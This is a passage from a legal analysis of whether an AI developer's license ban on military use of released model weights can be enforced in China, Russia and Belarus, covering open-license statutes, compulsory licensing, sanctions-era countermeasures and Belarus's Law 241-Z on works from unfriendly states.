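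Luohe could sue alone even though other programmers had contributed to VirtualApp, which is encouraging for collaborative projects such as BLOOM. But Luohe had tried to reserve commercial use for itself, and the Guangzhou court reportedly treated this as an extra restriction that the GPL does not permit. Version 3 of the GPL also allows recipients to remove further restrictions. A developer therefore cannot safely combine the GPL with a ban on military use.

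In *Wangjing v. Yibang*, a case before the Supreme People's Court, a company sued a rival for copying networking software it had built on GPL code. The rival argued that the plaintiff had itself violated the GPL by keeping its code secret. The court rejected this defense, holding that whether the plaintiff had violated the GPL was a separate question from whether it owned copyright in what it had written. By the same reasoning, a targeting firm might not escape liability by showing that the developer had trained its model on pirated books.

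These judgments make it hard to argue that public licenses have no force in China. A developer of weights would still have to establish its copyright, and it would be asking the court to restrain a supplier to the Chinese army, whereas the Luohe defendants were ordinary app companies.

### Russia's statute on open licenses

Russia used legislation to settle much of what other countries left to judges. Article 1286.1 of its Civil Code, in force since October 2014, recognizes open licenses as contracts that anyone can join on standard terms. The terms must be available to the public before use begins. No signature is needed, and the license may specify acts that count as acceptance, such as starting to use the work. Unless the license provides otherwise, it is free of charge and worldwide, and for software it lasts as long as the copyright.

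On paper, an American developer can show more easily under Russian law than under California law that a user accepted a license. A Russian firm that downloads weights from a page with a clear license may have entered a contract just by using them, if weights count as a copyrightable work. A firm that got the weights from a mirror without the license could still argue that it had no access to the terms.

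Article 1286.1 also lets the owner withdraw from the contract if a licensee passes on rights to the work on different terms. A developer could use this provision against a mirror that deletes a flow-down clause, but not against a firm that keeps the clause and uses the model to build a weapon. The developer would instead rely on Article 1237 against that firm, because it treats use outside the license's limits as infringement. The code's examples of use are acts such as copying, distributing and adapting, so a Russian judge could have to decide, much as the Ninth Circuit did in *MDY*, whether breaking a restriction on other kinds of acts infringes copyright.

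No Russian court appears to have applied Article 1286.1 to a ban on a type of use. An American developer suing today would also face the countermeasures Russia has adopted since 2022.

### Moving these cases to a state laboratory abroad

If a government laboratory downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them into the targeting model and ran it on its own network, how many of the enforcement methods that worked against Sitecom, Katzer and Orange would still work?

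The plaintiffs who won owned copyright in code that people had written. Katzer admitted copying Jacobsen's code and did not dispute his copyright. Such defendants had to rely on the license they had broken, because nothing else gave them permission. The laboratory can argue that nobody owns the weights, so it never needed permission. If its government has suspended American copyrights, it can also argue that it needed no permission to use any human-written code that came with the model. A compulsory license would give it permission besides that in the model's own license.

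The plaintiffs could also find the breach. Sitecom's firmware was on a public website, and Software Freedom Conservancy could buy a television and examine it. The laboratory, however, sells nothing and has no reason to publish. Even if the weights were under the GPL, the best-tested public license, the laboratory would not have to share modifications that it kept to itself. A court can order a defendant to disclose what it is running, but the developer first needs enough evidence to bring a case and a court that the laboratory will obey.

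Finally, the defendants had business to lose where the plaintiffs sued. The Munich injunction stopped Sitecom's German subsidiary from selling a router in Germany. Hancom, a Korean company, chose to defend itself in California and then settle. A state laboratory has no sales to stop, and it can claim sovereign immunity if the developer sues abroad.

Government contractors are more exposed to lawsuits. In the Orange case, Entr'ouvert sued the company that supplied the software for a French government website, not the government. A developer could likewise sue the firm that built the targeting system rather than the army. If the firm works in a country that has suspended American copyrights, its copying and deliveries there are lawful. But if it exports the system to Germany with the weights included, German law governs the copies it distributes in Germany, and the suspension is no defense.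 The developer could then examine a product and ask a German court to stop its sale, much as Welte did, if it could persuade the court that copyright covers the weights.

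## Russia since 2022

Russia is probably the country most often accused of repudiating foreign intellectual property. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its government stopped paying owners from hostile countries for certain uses of their patents, and officials and legislators proposed much harsher measures. As of December 2026, however, Russia has not suspended foreign copyrights. The American developer could still bring a copyright claim in Moscow against a firm that fine-tuned its weights for the Russian army. The developer would almost certainly lose, mostly for reasons unrelated to the measures that made headlines.

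### Decree 299

Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code lets the government authorize someone to use a patented invention without the owner's consent in an emergency related to defense, state security, or people's lives and health. The article also covers industrial designs and utility models, which are a simpler kind of patent for technical improvements. The owner is entitled to prompt notice and adequate compensation. In October 2021 the government set this compensation at 0.5 percent of the user's income from the invention, according to the *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022) by FIPS, an institute of the Russian patent office.

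On March 6, 2022, Decree 299 reduced to zero the compensation owed to patent owners tied to "unfriendly states" when the Russian government authorizes use of their inventions without consent. According to Khabarov, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, these ties include citizenship, place of registration, and the main place where the owner does business or earns revenue. "Unfriendly states" is the official label for countries whose nationals are subject to Russian countermeasures, and the list had 48 states at the time.

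Suppose the government authorizes the targeting firm to copy an American company's patented camera mount, and the firm earns 400 million rubles from products that contain it. Under the 2021 rule, the firm would have owed the patent owner 2 million rubles, about $24,000 at the November 2026 exchange rate, but under Decree 299 it owes nothing. A Chinese owner would still receive 2 million rubles, because China is not on the list. If the army built the mounts for itself and sold none, it would have owed nothing even under the 2021 rule, which set compensation as a share of revenue.

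*Russia Does Not Abolish Intellectual Property Rights* (2022), by the Russian law firm Gorodissky, corrected some news reports that Russia had abolished compensation for infringing the patents of owners from certain countries. A government authorization to use a patent benefits only the companies it names, so the patent owner can still sue everyone else and collect compensation in court. Sojuzpatent's *Government-Authorized Use of Patents in Russia* (2022) notes that each use also needs its own government decision.

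The government has made few such decisions. By March 2022 it had issued three, according to Gorodissky, all for the American company Gilead's patents on remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug. The third, issued the day before Decree 299, provided for no payment. Applications now go to a government subcommittee, which has produced ten orders in about two years, concerning essentially two drugs, according to *Изобретателей не спросят*, a November 2026 article in the business daily Kommersant.

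The zero rate is hard to reconcile with TRIPS. FIPS defends the mechanism under Article 30, which allows limited exceptions to patents. Gorodissky refers instead to Article 31, which specifically covers government-authorized use and requires adequate remuneration. The firm concedes that one could argue paying nothing violates both Article 31 and Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code.

Russian companies can also ask a court for a compulsory license. Under Article 1362, a judge can grant one if a patent owner has left an invention unused, or made too little use of it, for several years and refuses to license it on ordinary terms. Most of these disputes concern medicines, and Kommersant reported in July 2026 that the courts had decided them inconsistently. The government therefore wants to send them all to the specialized Intellectual Property Court, and Kommersant later reported that a bill to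 do so had passed its first reading in November. An early draft set January 1, 2027 as the starting date, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Restrictions and measures of state support for business* (2026).

A bill from January 2025 would make Article 1360 much easier to use. According to B1's *New draft law on compulsory patent licenses* (2025), federal agencies could list patents that nobody was using enough in Russia, and national economic development would become a sufficient reason to license them. The owner would normally have 90 days to agree on a license with the applicant. For defense uses, the agency would not even have to notify the owner.

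All these rules deal with patents, utility models and designs. Neither article gives the government or a court power over software copyright. If the developer had patented a technique its model uses, the targeting firm might obtain permission to use the technique for free, but it would still need permission to copy the weights, assuming copyright covers them.

### The proposals for software

The same week's headlines about legal software piracy had some basis in a draft plan of countermeasures, obtained by the press, that proposed abolishing criminal and administrative liability for pirating software. According to Gorodissky, the digital ministry and Russian software associations opposed the idea, and an updated draft left it out. The updated draft kept a proposal for compulsory licenses for software.

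That proposal soon became part of a wider one. Hollywood studios had just stopped releasing films in Russia when the newspaper Vedomosti reported in April 2022 that the government was drafting a bill to extend compulsory licensing to copyright, according to Managing IP's *Primer*. Under the bill, a Russian licensee could ask a court for a license if a company from an unfriendly state had arbitrarily ended their agreement.

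Nearly four years later, Russia was still considering the scheme. According to IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026), a submission to the US government by a coalition of American copyright industries, it would apply when the foreign partner withdrew for reasons other than the licensee's breach.

Under this wording, if a developer ended the targeting firm's license because the firm was building a weapon, it would be acting on a breach, and the firm would not qualify for a new license from a court. If the developer canceled the licenses of all Russian users in protest against the war, the firm could ask a court for a new license, which might omit the ban on military use. A developer worried about this bill should therefore terminate only the licenses of users who breach them.

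A more radical bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on June 19, 2024. According to *IP owners from “unfriendly” states may soon be deprived of their rights* (Semenov, 2024), the bill would declare all intellectual property of owners from unfriendly states invalid in Russia. If the government later took a country off the list, owners from that country would have to wait at least three more years to recover their rights.

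This would be a suspension in the full sense, and in Russia it would probably end the contract too, because Article 1235 of the Civil Code ends a license agreement when the exclusive right behind it ends. The targeting firm would lose its license but would no longer need one, and the ban on military use would end with the agreement. Semenov expected the bill to cause trouble even for Russian companies that operate under foreign licenses, because those licenses would become invalid.

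The Duma does not appear to have passed the bill. World IP Review's *IP in Russia*, a September 2026 article by a trademark specialist, describes Russia as still processing foreigners' IP applications and hearing their cases. Belarus did enact a statute on works from states it considers unfriendly.

Russians have continued to propose compulsory licenses for copyright, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with technology. At a legal forum in St. Petersburg in 2026, speakers suggested them for Soviet works whose rights belong to heirs abroad. Vladimir Mashkov, who runs a Moscow theater, complained that an heir in the United States had not answered an offer of royalties for a play by Alexander Volodin, according to *Как лицензировать культурное наследие* (Golitsin, 2026).

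The penalties for piracy remained in law, but prosecutors largely stopped using them. IIPA cites interior ministry figures of 423 registered copyright crimes in 2020, 317 in 2021 and none in 2022, after which the ministry stopped publishing them. Administrative fines continued but were small. In 2024, fines in 116 cases totaled 1,643,000 rubles, or about 14,000 rubles each. For criminal law, Russia's position since 2022 is closer to non-enforcement than to suspension. A firm that copies software illegally is still breaking the law, and a future government could prosecute it if the time limit had not run out.

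### Peppa Pig and the foreign brands

The civil courts briefly seemed likely to go further than the government. Entertainment One, the British company that owned the cartoon character Peppa Pig, had sued the trader Ivan Kozhevnikov in 2021 over unauthorized images. It sought 20,000 rubles each for trademark and copyright infringement, according to Trademark Lawyer Magazine.

On March 3, 2022, a commercial court in the Kirov region dismissed a British company's copyright claim. According to *Copyright claims dismissed because of “Western sanctions”* (Richter, 2022), the court accepted that foreigners normally have the same rights as Russians. But it held that the claim was an abuse of rights because the United Kingdom had imposed sanctions. It cited Article 10 of the Civil Code, which forbids exercising a right purely to harm someone, and relied on a presidential decree issued three days earlier.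 Richter points out that this decree restricted dealings in foreign currency and securities and did not concern copyright.

An appeal court reversed the judgment in late June. It held that Russia guarantees equal protection to foreign organizations' intellectual property, citing the constitution and treaties including the Berne Convention. It also held that filing a claim cannot in itself be bad faith. Entertainment One received 20,000 rubles. Zuykov and partners' *The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in the Peppa Pig case* (2022) adds that the Intellectual Property Court had already taken the position that a plaintiff's location in an unfriendly state is no reason to refuse protection.

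It is unclear how many other judges had followed the Kirov court. Richter mentions 21 similar suits by owners from unfriendly states, of which courts dismissed 18 and upheld three, but does not say whether the plaintiffs' nationality decided them. Gorodissky wrote in a 2025 review that no court decision had denied protection to owners from these countries. That can be true only if it excludes decisions that higher courts reversed, such as the Kirov court's.

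Later rulings for foreign companies mostly concern trademarks. An owner can lose a Russian trademark after three years without using it, and many Western companies that left Russia in 2022 reached the three-year mark in 2025. The Intellectual Property Court considered more than 500 such cases that year and allowed 45 percent of the claims, according to MV Legal's *How the IP Court's New Approach Saves Famous Foreign Trademarks*.

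The court still protected several famous brands. It dismissed claims filed in 2024 and 2025 against the Nokia, Michelin, Hugo Boss and Ray-Ban marks because the challengers had no honest commercial interest in canceling them or were abusing the procedure, World IP Review reports. Apple also won a dispute over a Russian entrepreneur's mark, in which the court held that Apple had not lost its right to protect its trademarks by suspending business in Russia (Mondaq, *Entrepreneur bites back at Apple in trademark dispute*). But Ericsson lost part of its protection in October 2024 because cooling components inside its telecom equipment did not count as use of the mark on cooling products, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Trademark Wars*.

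IIPA nevertheless writes that American owners' ability to bring civil suits in Russia has "completely ceased". This is wrong about Russian courts in general, but it may be true of IIPA's own members, which are film, music, game and publishing companies, many of which have left the country. Like them, a developer of model weights would be suing over copyright, and most of the encouraging rulings concern trademarks. However, copyright does not lapse through lack of use, so a developer that has never done business in Russia would not lose its copyright by staying away.

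Russia's parallel import policy, also cited as evidence of repudiation, has little bearing on weights. It lets importers bring in genuine branded goods, such as servers, without the trademark owner's consent, but it does not allow anyone to copy software. The policy covers only products on an official list, according to World IP Review, and ordinary trademark protection applies to everything else.

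### Temporary administration

Since March 2026, Russia has been discussing a new way to use the intellectual property rights of companies that have left. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak said a temporary administrator would take over these rights and license them to manufacturers, who could use the inventions in products for the Russian market. Rospatent, the patent office, promised details by the middle of the year. In November, Rospatent and the economy ministry told Kommersant they were still discussing the plan with other departments.

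On December 1, Kommersant reported a narrower proposal. Delovaya Rossiya, a business association, had asked President Putin to put rights in medicines from unfriendly states under temporary administration by Rospatent. A trial could cover 25 drugs, mostly for rare diseases (RBC, 2026, *В России предложили ввести временное управление зарубежными лекарствами*). RIA Novosti reported the next day that the government and the relevant ministries were considering the proposal.

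Neither version mentions software, and Novak's description fits patents best. If the government extended the plan to copyright, temporary administration could hurt a developer more than an ordinary compulsory license. The administrator could give the targeting firm a license without the ban on military use. It might also take over the right to sue, so that a Russian agency, rather than the developer, would decide whether to enforce the developer's own license in Russia.

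Much would depend on which companies count as having left Russia. A developer that publishes weights worldwide may never have had an office there, and its model remains as easy to download in Russia as anywhere else.

### The 2026 law on AI models

In July 2026, Putin signed a law intended mainly to support Russian AI, but it also affects copyright. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law applies to "large fundamental" models with at least a billion parameters and defines them as computer programs.

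That definition could help the American developer. The Civil Code protects computer programs as literary works, so if a large model is a program, the developer can argue that copyright covers its weights. American and Chinese law have no comparable definition.

The firm could answer that the law defines the term to regulate models and does not state that anyone owns them. The law also treats parameters as distinct from software in at least one place. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists a model's "structure, software and configurable parameters" as separate characteristics that a Russian company must control for the model to qualify for a certain status. And the Civil Code still requires an author whose creative work produced the program, a requirement that is hard to meet for weights elsewhere.

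The law's history also favors the firm. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation said the original draft undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters then removed its provisions on who owns works that AI creates, so they probably did not intend a definition to settle who owns the models themselves.

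The law's other effect on copyright is an exception for training. Developers of models with the official status of "sovereign" or "national" may analyze copyrighted works and copy them briefly into computer memory for training, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. The exception's wording, as quoted in a July 2026 post on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, does not distinguish between Russian and foreign works. The exception therefore favors Russian developers without singling out copyright owners from unfriendly states.

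If weights are works, released weights are publicly available works. A Russian company fine-tuning them into a national model could argue that the exception covers the copies it loads into memory. The exception does not cover the finished model, which the company keeps and distributes, because it allows only short-term copies. The rules on the two statuses take effect on March 1, 2027, so probably nobody has been able to rely on the exception yet.

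### What Russians build on

The law provides for Russian companies' use of foreign weights. A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage, but a national model may include foreign components, including other models, if their owners distribute them under an open-source license. Denuo says that Russian businesses often build on released Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Yandex, the country's largest search company, said in 2025 that it had used Qwen's weights as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro.

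Whether a model whose license bans military use could serve as such a component depends on the meaning of "open". Programmers usually reserve "open source" for licenses without use restrictions. Article 1286.1 of the Civil Code uses "open license" much more broadly, for standard terms that anyone can accept, so Meta's Llama 2 license could qualify. But a company that wants the status would have an easier time with Qwen, since many Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

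The best-documented use by people connected with the Russian military also involved Qwen. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malicious software that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The software sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, which returned commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

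The hackers did not violate a ban on military use, because that version of Qwen is licensed under Apache 2.0, which contains no such ban. LameHug accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a downloaded copy, so the company could cut off the accounts involved.

No Russian paper seems comparable to the ChatBIT paper, in which army researchers named the model they had used, although its license forbade their work. The lack of such a paper is weak evidence that the Russian army avoids these models, because the army has little reason to publish what it uses.

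### The developer sues in Moscow

Suppose the targeting firm is a private company in Moscow. It downloaded the American weights from a page that displayed the license, fine-tuned them and delivered the fine-tuned model to the defense ministry. The developer sues the firm for copyright infringement in the Moscow commercial court.

A developer that sues must first prove that it owns the rights it claims. Russia's Supreme Court has held that copyright originally belongs to the human author, so a company must show how the author's rights passed to it. Mondaq's *Shocked readers IP in Russia in the news media* describes a case in which the plaintiff offered a notarized statement from its financial director, a kind of document that Russian law does not provide for. A software company can usually produce employment contracts for the programmers who wrote its code. A model developer can produce employment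 contracts too, but it would have to explain which employees created the weights.

If the court accepts that the developer owns the weights, the license is a smaller problem than it would be in many countries. Russian law recognizes open licenses and treats use outside their limits as infringement. The firm needed permission to modify the model, and the developer gave it only for non-military purposes.

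The firm would then argue abuse of rights. After the Peppa Pig case, it could not rely on the developer's nationality alone. But according to Gorodissky, courts do consider a party's specific behavior, and on that ground the firm would have a much stronger argument than Kozhevnikov did. Entertainment One wanted money from a trader who had copied its character, whereas the developer wants a Russian court to stop a supplier from equipping the Russian army during a war. Because the developer gave the model to everyone else for free, the firm could say that the developer has no financial interest to protect and is suing only to do harm. The argument would be even stronger if the developer also supplied the American military, as Meta does.

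A judge who wanted to rule for the firm could therefore do so without ignoring the appeal decision in Peppa Pig or waiting for a new statute. The result could be quite different if the firm had broken a different term, for instance by selling the model to Russian hospitals under its own name. The developer would then be in much the same position as any other foreign owner whose product a local company had taken.

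A copyright owner that won in a Russian court might still gain little. The Civil Code lets the owner claim compensation without proving its loss, starting at 10,000 rubles and rising into the millions at the court's discretion. The owner can instead ask for twice the normal price of a license, but that amount is zero for weights released for free. An order to stop using the model would be more valuable, but it is the remedy a Russian judge would be least willing to grant.

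The developer might also be unable to move the money out of Russia. Under a presidential decree of May 2022, Russian companies can pay certain foreign owners of intellectual property in rubles, into special "type O" accounts at Russian banks. The decree covers, among others, owners from unfriendly states that supported sanctions or stopped doing business in Russia. These owners need official permission to transfer the money abroad. The decree deals mainly with license fees, but the firm could argue that it also applies to compensation for infringement.

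### Suing elsewhere

A developer that expects to lose in Moscow might prefer to sue for breach of contract in California. Russia has had a way to counter such suits since 2020, two years before the invasion.

Article 248.1 of the Commercial Procedure Code gives Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving people and companies under foreign sanctions. A contract that sends disputes to a foreign court normally overrides this, unless sanctions obstruct the sanctioned party's access to justice there. In 2021, in a dispute between the tram maker Uraltransmash and the Polish company PESA, the Supreme Court held that the sanctions themselves are enough to show such obstruction, so the sanctioned party does not have to prove that the foreign court would treat it unfairly.

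A firm that makes targeting systems for the Russian army is very likely to be under American sanctions. It could therefore disregard a clause like the one in Llama 2's license, which sends all disputes to California. A Russian court would not recognize a California judgment against the firm if the firm had objected to the case going ahead there. Article 248.1 makes an exception if the firm defends itself in California without objecting.

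Arbitration might have helped Meta in China, but in Russia it is not much safer than litigation. Russia's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges may presume arbitrators from states Russia deems unfriendly are not impartial.

Article 248.2 lets the firm ask a Russian court to forbid the developer from starting or continuing the California case. If the developer disobeys, the court can order it to pay the firm up to the full amount the developer is claiming in California, plus costs.

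How much this matters depends on whether the developer has assets in Russia, as Google did. In 2020 Google closed the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a channel owned by a businessman under American sanctions. A Moscow court applied Article 248.1 despite the jurisdiction clauses in Google's terms, and in 2021 it ordered the company to restore the account or pay a daily penalty that kept doubling. Bailiffs later seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy in 2022.

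The case also shows how a state can pressure a developer that controls access to a hosted model. A sanctioned firm whose account the developer had closed could sue in Moscow to have it restored. A developer without Russian assets could ignore the court's order, but the firm might try to enforce the resulting penalty in other countries, as Russian media companies have tried to do against Google.

### When the user is the defense ministry

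If the ministry downloaded and fine-tuned the weights itself, the developer could in theory sue it in Moscow. The ministry could not claim sovereign immunity in its own country's courts, whereas the Chinese army's academy could in California. Article 1360 would not be a defense either, because it does not cover copyright.

The developer would struggle to obtain evidence, because a weapons program is normally a state secret and no private supplier would advertise the product. Unless someone leaked the model or captured a device that contained it, the developer could not show which weights the ministry had used. The developer would also need Russian lawyers willing to bring the case and a judge willing to order the ministry to open its files.

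Even if the developer won in court, it could not have bailiffs seize the ministry's computers. Russian law requires creditors of the state to present the court's order to the treasury authorities and wait for payment from the budget. The payment might then go into a type O account.

The government could also change the rules during the case. The 2026 law allows the president to issue special rules for large models used in defense, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). That provision does not mention foreign licenses, and a decree that overrode them would arguably conflict with the Civil Code. No foreign developer appears to have sued the ministry over a model, so it has not yet needed such a decree.

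## Belarus's law on works from unfriendly states

Belarus has enacted the kind of law that Russia has only discussed. Law 241-Z, which President Alexander Lukashenko signed on January 3, 2023, lets people in Belarus use some foreign works without the owner's consent, and it expressly covers computer programs. It is probably the closest precedent for a state overriding an AI developer's ban on military use. But the government does not appear to have taken the steps needed to apply it to software, and the law is due to expire on December 31, 2026.

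### The conditions

Suppose the targeting firm is in Minsk and wants to use the American developer's weights despite the ban. Article 1 of Law 241-Z would require all of the following:

1. The owner has ties to a state on the government's list of unfriendly states, or is under the control of someone who does.
2. The owner has forbidden the use of the program in Belarus or has not consented to it.
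3. The program was lawfully made public.
4. The owner is on a separate state list of owners of computer programs.

Citizenship, registration, main place of business and main source of profit all count as ties to an unfriendly state. The law also covers companies controlled by owners from unfriendly states, wherever they are registered, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its copyrights to a subsidiary in Dubai.

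Released weights are lawfully public, but weights stolen from a developer that only hosts its model are not. The leaked weights of the first LLaMA are harder to classify.

Summaries of the law often omit the list of owners. Of two law firms that summarize it, GRATA International gives only the other three conditions, but Sorainen (2023) includes the list.

The law lets only state broadcasters, film distributors and cinemas use films without consent. It sets no such limit on who may use computer programs, so an arms maker could qualify. The firm would not have to negotiate with the developer or ask a court for permission, as it might under an ordinary compulsory license. Use under the law does not count as infringement (Richter, 2023, *Waiver on copyrighted objects from "unfriendly countries"*).

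### The missing list of software owners

As of March 6, 2023, Sorainen knew of no published lists of owners. That October, the government adopted Resolution 696, which sets out how owners get onto the lists. According to REVERA's *The procedure for forming and maintaining lists of right holders*, the resolution covers owners of films and broadcasts, whom the Ministry of Information selects, but not owners of computer programs or music.

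The government does not seem to have passed a later resolution on software. If it hasn't, the Minsk firm cannot yet rely on Law 241-Z, because no agency is responsible for listing the developer. The government could change this with another resolution, without going back to parliament. Because the list names owners rather than works, one entry could cover every model the developer has released.

### Is the United States an unfriendly state?

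Sources disagree on whether Belarus's list of unfriendly states includes the United States. Pozirk's *Belarusian government legalizes piracy, gray imports*, a news report from January 2023, leaves it out. Richter includes it, citing the government regulation of April 2022 that created the list.

A later decree supports Richter. In January 2026 the government extended a ban on labeling imported alcohol in countries that commit unfriendly acts against Belarus. AK&M's *Belarus extends ban on labeling of imported alcoholic beverages* (2026) lists the same countries as Pozirk, plus the United States. Pozirk's omission therefore looks like a mistake, and an American developer should assume it meets the nationality condition.

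### The import rules are separate

Articles 3 to 5 of the law deal with parallel imports, which Russia also allows, and apply to intellectual property owners from any foreign country, friendly or not. The goods must be on a list of products essential to the domestic market, and the owner, or someone with the owner's consent, must already have put them on sale somewhere. While goods are on the list, customs officers stop protecting the intellectual property in them at the border.

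In *Improvement of the regulation of the restrictions on exclusive rights*, GRATA International expected the lists to include medicines, metals and building materials, but as of September 20, 2023, Sorainen knew of no published list of goods either.

Pozirk's report and IIPA both conflate the two sets of rules. IIPA describes the conditions for importing essential goods, then blames the law for cinemas that show unlicensed films. But showing a film is not importing goods, and any legal protection these cinemas have comes from Article 1.

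A firm that downloads weights is not importing goods either. The import rules could matter if the developer or a licensed manufacturer sold a device, such as a camera, with the model inside. If cameras were on the list, a Belarusian buyer could import one and use the built-in model for the camera's intended purpose. The rules would not obviously allow anyone to extract the weights and fine-tune them for weapons.

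### A ban on military use under Article 1

Ordinary Belarusian copyright law is unusually favorable to use restrictions. Losev (2025), a law scholar at the Belarusian State University, explains in *К вопросу о пределах осуществления исключительных прав* that running a program is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights there. Even someone who lawfully holds a copy may run it only on the owner's terms. An army that ran unmodified weights in breach of their license could therefore be infringing copyright in Belarus, if the weights count as a program, whereas in California it would probably only be breaching a contract, because of the *MDY* decision. Law 241-Z can thus take away a right that the developer would not have had in California.

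No court appears to have decided how the law applies to a license that permits most uses and forbids a few, so any answer is an inference from the text. A Minsk hospital that uses the model to read X-rays already has the developer's permission and does not need the state's. The targeting firm lacks the developer's permission because the license forbids using the model for targeting. If a court asks whether the owner consented to that particular use, the ban itself meets the law's condition that the owner has forbidden it, and the firm may then use the model for targeting despite the license.

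The developer would reply that it has consented to the use of its model in Belarus, as it has everywhere else, and that the law is aimed at owners who refuse to supply the country. The rules on films give this some support. An organization that obtains consent from a listed owner must propose that the ministry remove that owner from the list, which suggests that the government sees owners as either cooperating or refusing. But copyright owners routinely permit some uses and not others, so a court could easily consider each use separately. A Belarusian judge would presumably prefer to do so if the user supplied the country's army.

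The law's stated purposes may give the developer a better argument. Article 1 permits use in order to keep information and communication infrastructure running, support digital development, improve information security, develop society's intellectual and moral potential, and provide access to world culture and current events. It does not mention defense. Law 243-Z, dated six days later, let the government grant compulsory licenses for patents on grounds of national security and defense, which suggests that the omission from Article 1 may have been deliberate. But a court might accept a targeting system as digital development, and Article 1 does not clearly require every use to serve one of its purposes.

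If Article 1 applies, the state's permission does not include the developer's ban on military use. The firm must pay any fee that is due and report its use to the patent authority, but the law does not require it to follow the developer's other terms. The law adds no such ban of its own for software.

### The fee, and what free weights would cost

Users pay the fee into an account of the National Center of Intellectual Property, the Belarusian patent authority. The center may deduct up to 20 percent for its costs and must hold the rest for three years in case the owner claims it. The center then has three months to transfer unclaimed money to the state budget.

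Resolution 696 set the fee at 0.1 base values for a film and 10 base values for a broadcast program, regardless of length or manner of use. Belarus calculates official charges in base values, each worth 40 rubles from January 1, 2024, according to *Оплата за пользование учебниками в 2024/2025 учебном году*, a notice to parents about textbook fees.

A cinema that used an American film in March 2024 would therefore have owed 4 rubles, or a little over a dollar. The center could keep up to 0.80 rubles, leaving at least 3.20 for the studio. If the studio did not claim the money by March 2027, the center would have to pass it to the budget by June. By comparison, the notice lists a price of 20 rubles for using a set of school textbooks.

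The government has not set a fee for software. If it adopted the film rate, the targeting firm would pay 4 rubles for a model that may have cost many millions of dollars to train.

The firm might not owe even that much for weights that the developer gives away, because Article 2 of the law waives the fee if the owner allows use without payment. The firm could point out that anyone may download the model for free. But to use the model under Article 1, it must also argue that the developer forbade its use, and it cannot easily claim that the developer both forbade military use and allowed it free of charge. If a court looks at each use separately, the developer never offered military use for free, and the firm owes the fee. If the court looks at the model as a whole, no fee is due, but the developer has consented to its use in Belarus and the firm loses the protection of Article 1.

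The developer might learn something from the report the firm must file with the center, but the law does not expressly give owners the right to see these reports. A military supplier would also have good reason to describe its use vaguely.

### Do weights count as a program?

Article 1 covers computer programs, films, music and broadcasts, so the law applies to weights if they count as a program. The firm does not need the law if copyright does not protect weights at all.

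The developer would do best if Belarusian copyright protected the weights as a work other than a program, such as a compilation of data. The firm would then need permission to copy and modify them, and Law 241-Z would not provide it. But the developer could no longer argue that running the weights is an exclusive right, because that rule applies only to programs. The developer would also have to show that the selection or arrangement was creative, which is unlikely.

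Ordinary software that comes with the weights is much easier to classify. The law would let the firm use it too if the developer were on the list.

### Would a contract survive?

Belarus, like Russia, recognizes open licenses. Under amendments that mostly took effect in May 2020, a user can enter into one by starting to use the work, as Sorainen's *Amended copyright law* explains. The terms must be publicly available beforehand. A firm that downloaded the weights from the developer's page may therefore have promised not to use them for military purposes.

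Law 241-Z removes the need for consent but does not cancel contracts. The developer could argue that the firm's promise remains binding even if the firm could now get the same permission from the state. This argument is stronger if the firm began using the model before the developer was on the list, since the license was then its only permission. A firm that started afterwards could argue that it used the model under the statute and never accepted the license.

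A Minsk judge would probably side with the firm in either case, because enforcing a contract that blocked the use would defeat the purpose of the law. A California court would be freer to enforce the promise, but the developer would still need to find assets that the firm holds outside Belarus.

### Can the file leave Belarus?

Law 241-Z concerns owners who refuse to let people use their works "on the territory" of Belarus, and Belarus cannot grant permission under another country's copyright law. If the firm sends the fine-tuned weights to a customer in Poland, Polish law governs the copy the customer makes, and Russian law would govern a copy made in Russia.

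The firm could avoid this problem by keeping the weights on a server in Minsk and letting foreign customers send requests to it. The customers would receive the model's answers without copying the weights, so copyright would give the developer little help in their countries, even if those countries fully protected the weights.

### How Belarus has used the law

IIPA, which represents the affected industries, reports that Belarusian cinemas openly show unlicensed films without consequences and attributes this to Law 241-Z. It does not say whether the films' studios were on the Ministry of Information's list. If they were not, the cinemas may be breaking even the new law, and the actual problem is that the authorities are not stopping them.

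IIPA also accuses the government of profiting from piracy through the unclaimed fees. At the 2024 rate, fees for a thousand films would bring in only 4,000 rubles, so cinemas' ticket sales are probably worth far more. The fees have also had little time to reach the budget, since the government set them in October 2023 and the center must keep the money for three years.

No documented case seems to exist of anyone using the law to run foreign software, let alone an AI model.

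### The justification and the Berne objection

Losev writes that foreign sanctions and some owners' boycott of the Belarusian market made a temporary law necessary. Pozirk quotes the authorities as aiming to stabilize the economy and prevent critical shortages, though that aim has more to do with the import rules. Both reasons fit a film studio that stopped supplying Belarus better than a developer whose weights anyone in Minsk can download, because forbidding one kind of use does not cause a shortage of the model.

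IIPA calls the law a flagrant violation of Belarus's treaty obligations, including the Berne Convention's rule of national treatment. The objection is strong, since an American software company can lose its right to refuse permission because of where it is based, while a Belarusian company in the same position keeps that right.

Belarus could try to defend the law as a permissible exception to copyright. The law would have to pass the three-step test, which appears in Berne and in Article 13 of TRIPS and which Losev calls the universal standard for new exceptions. The government might argue that the law does not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work whose owner refuses to do business in Belarus. But this would not explain why the exception depends on the owner's nationality.

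Belarus is not a WTO member (Uspenskiy et al., 2023), so the United States cannot use the WTO's dispute system. Its remaining option is the International Court of Justice, if neither country has opted out. IIPA asks Washington for a much milder measure, keeping Belarus on its Watch List of countries with inadequate protection of intellectual property.

### What happens after December 31

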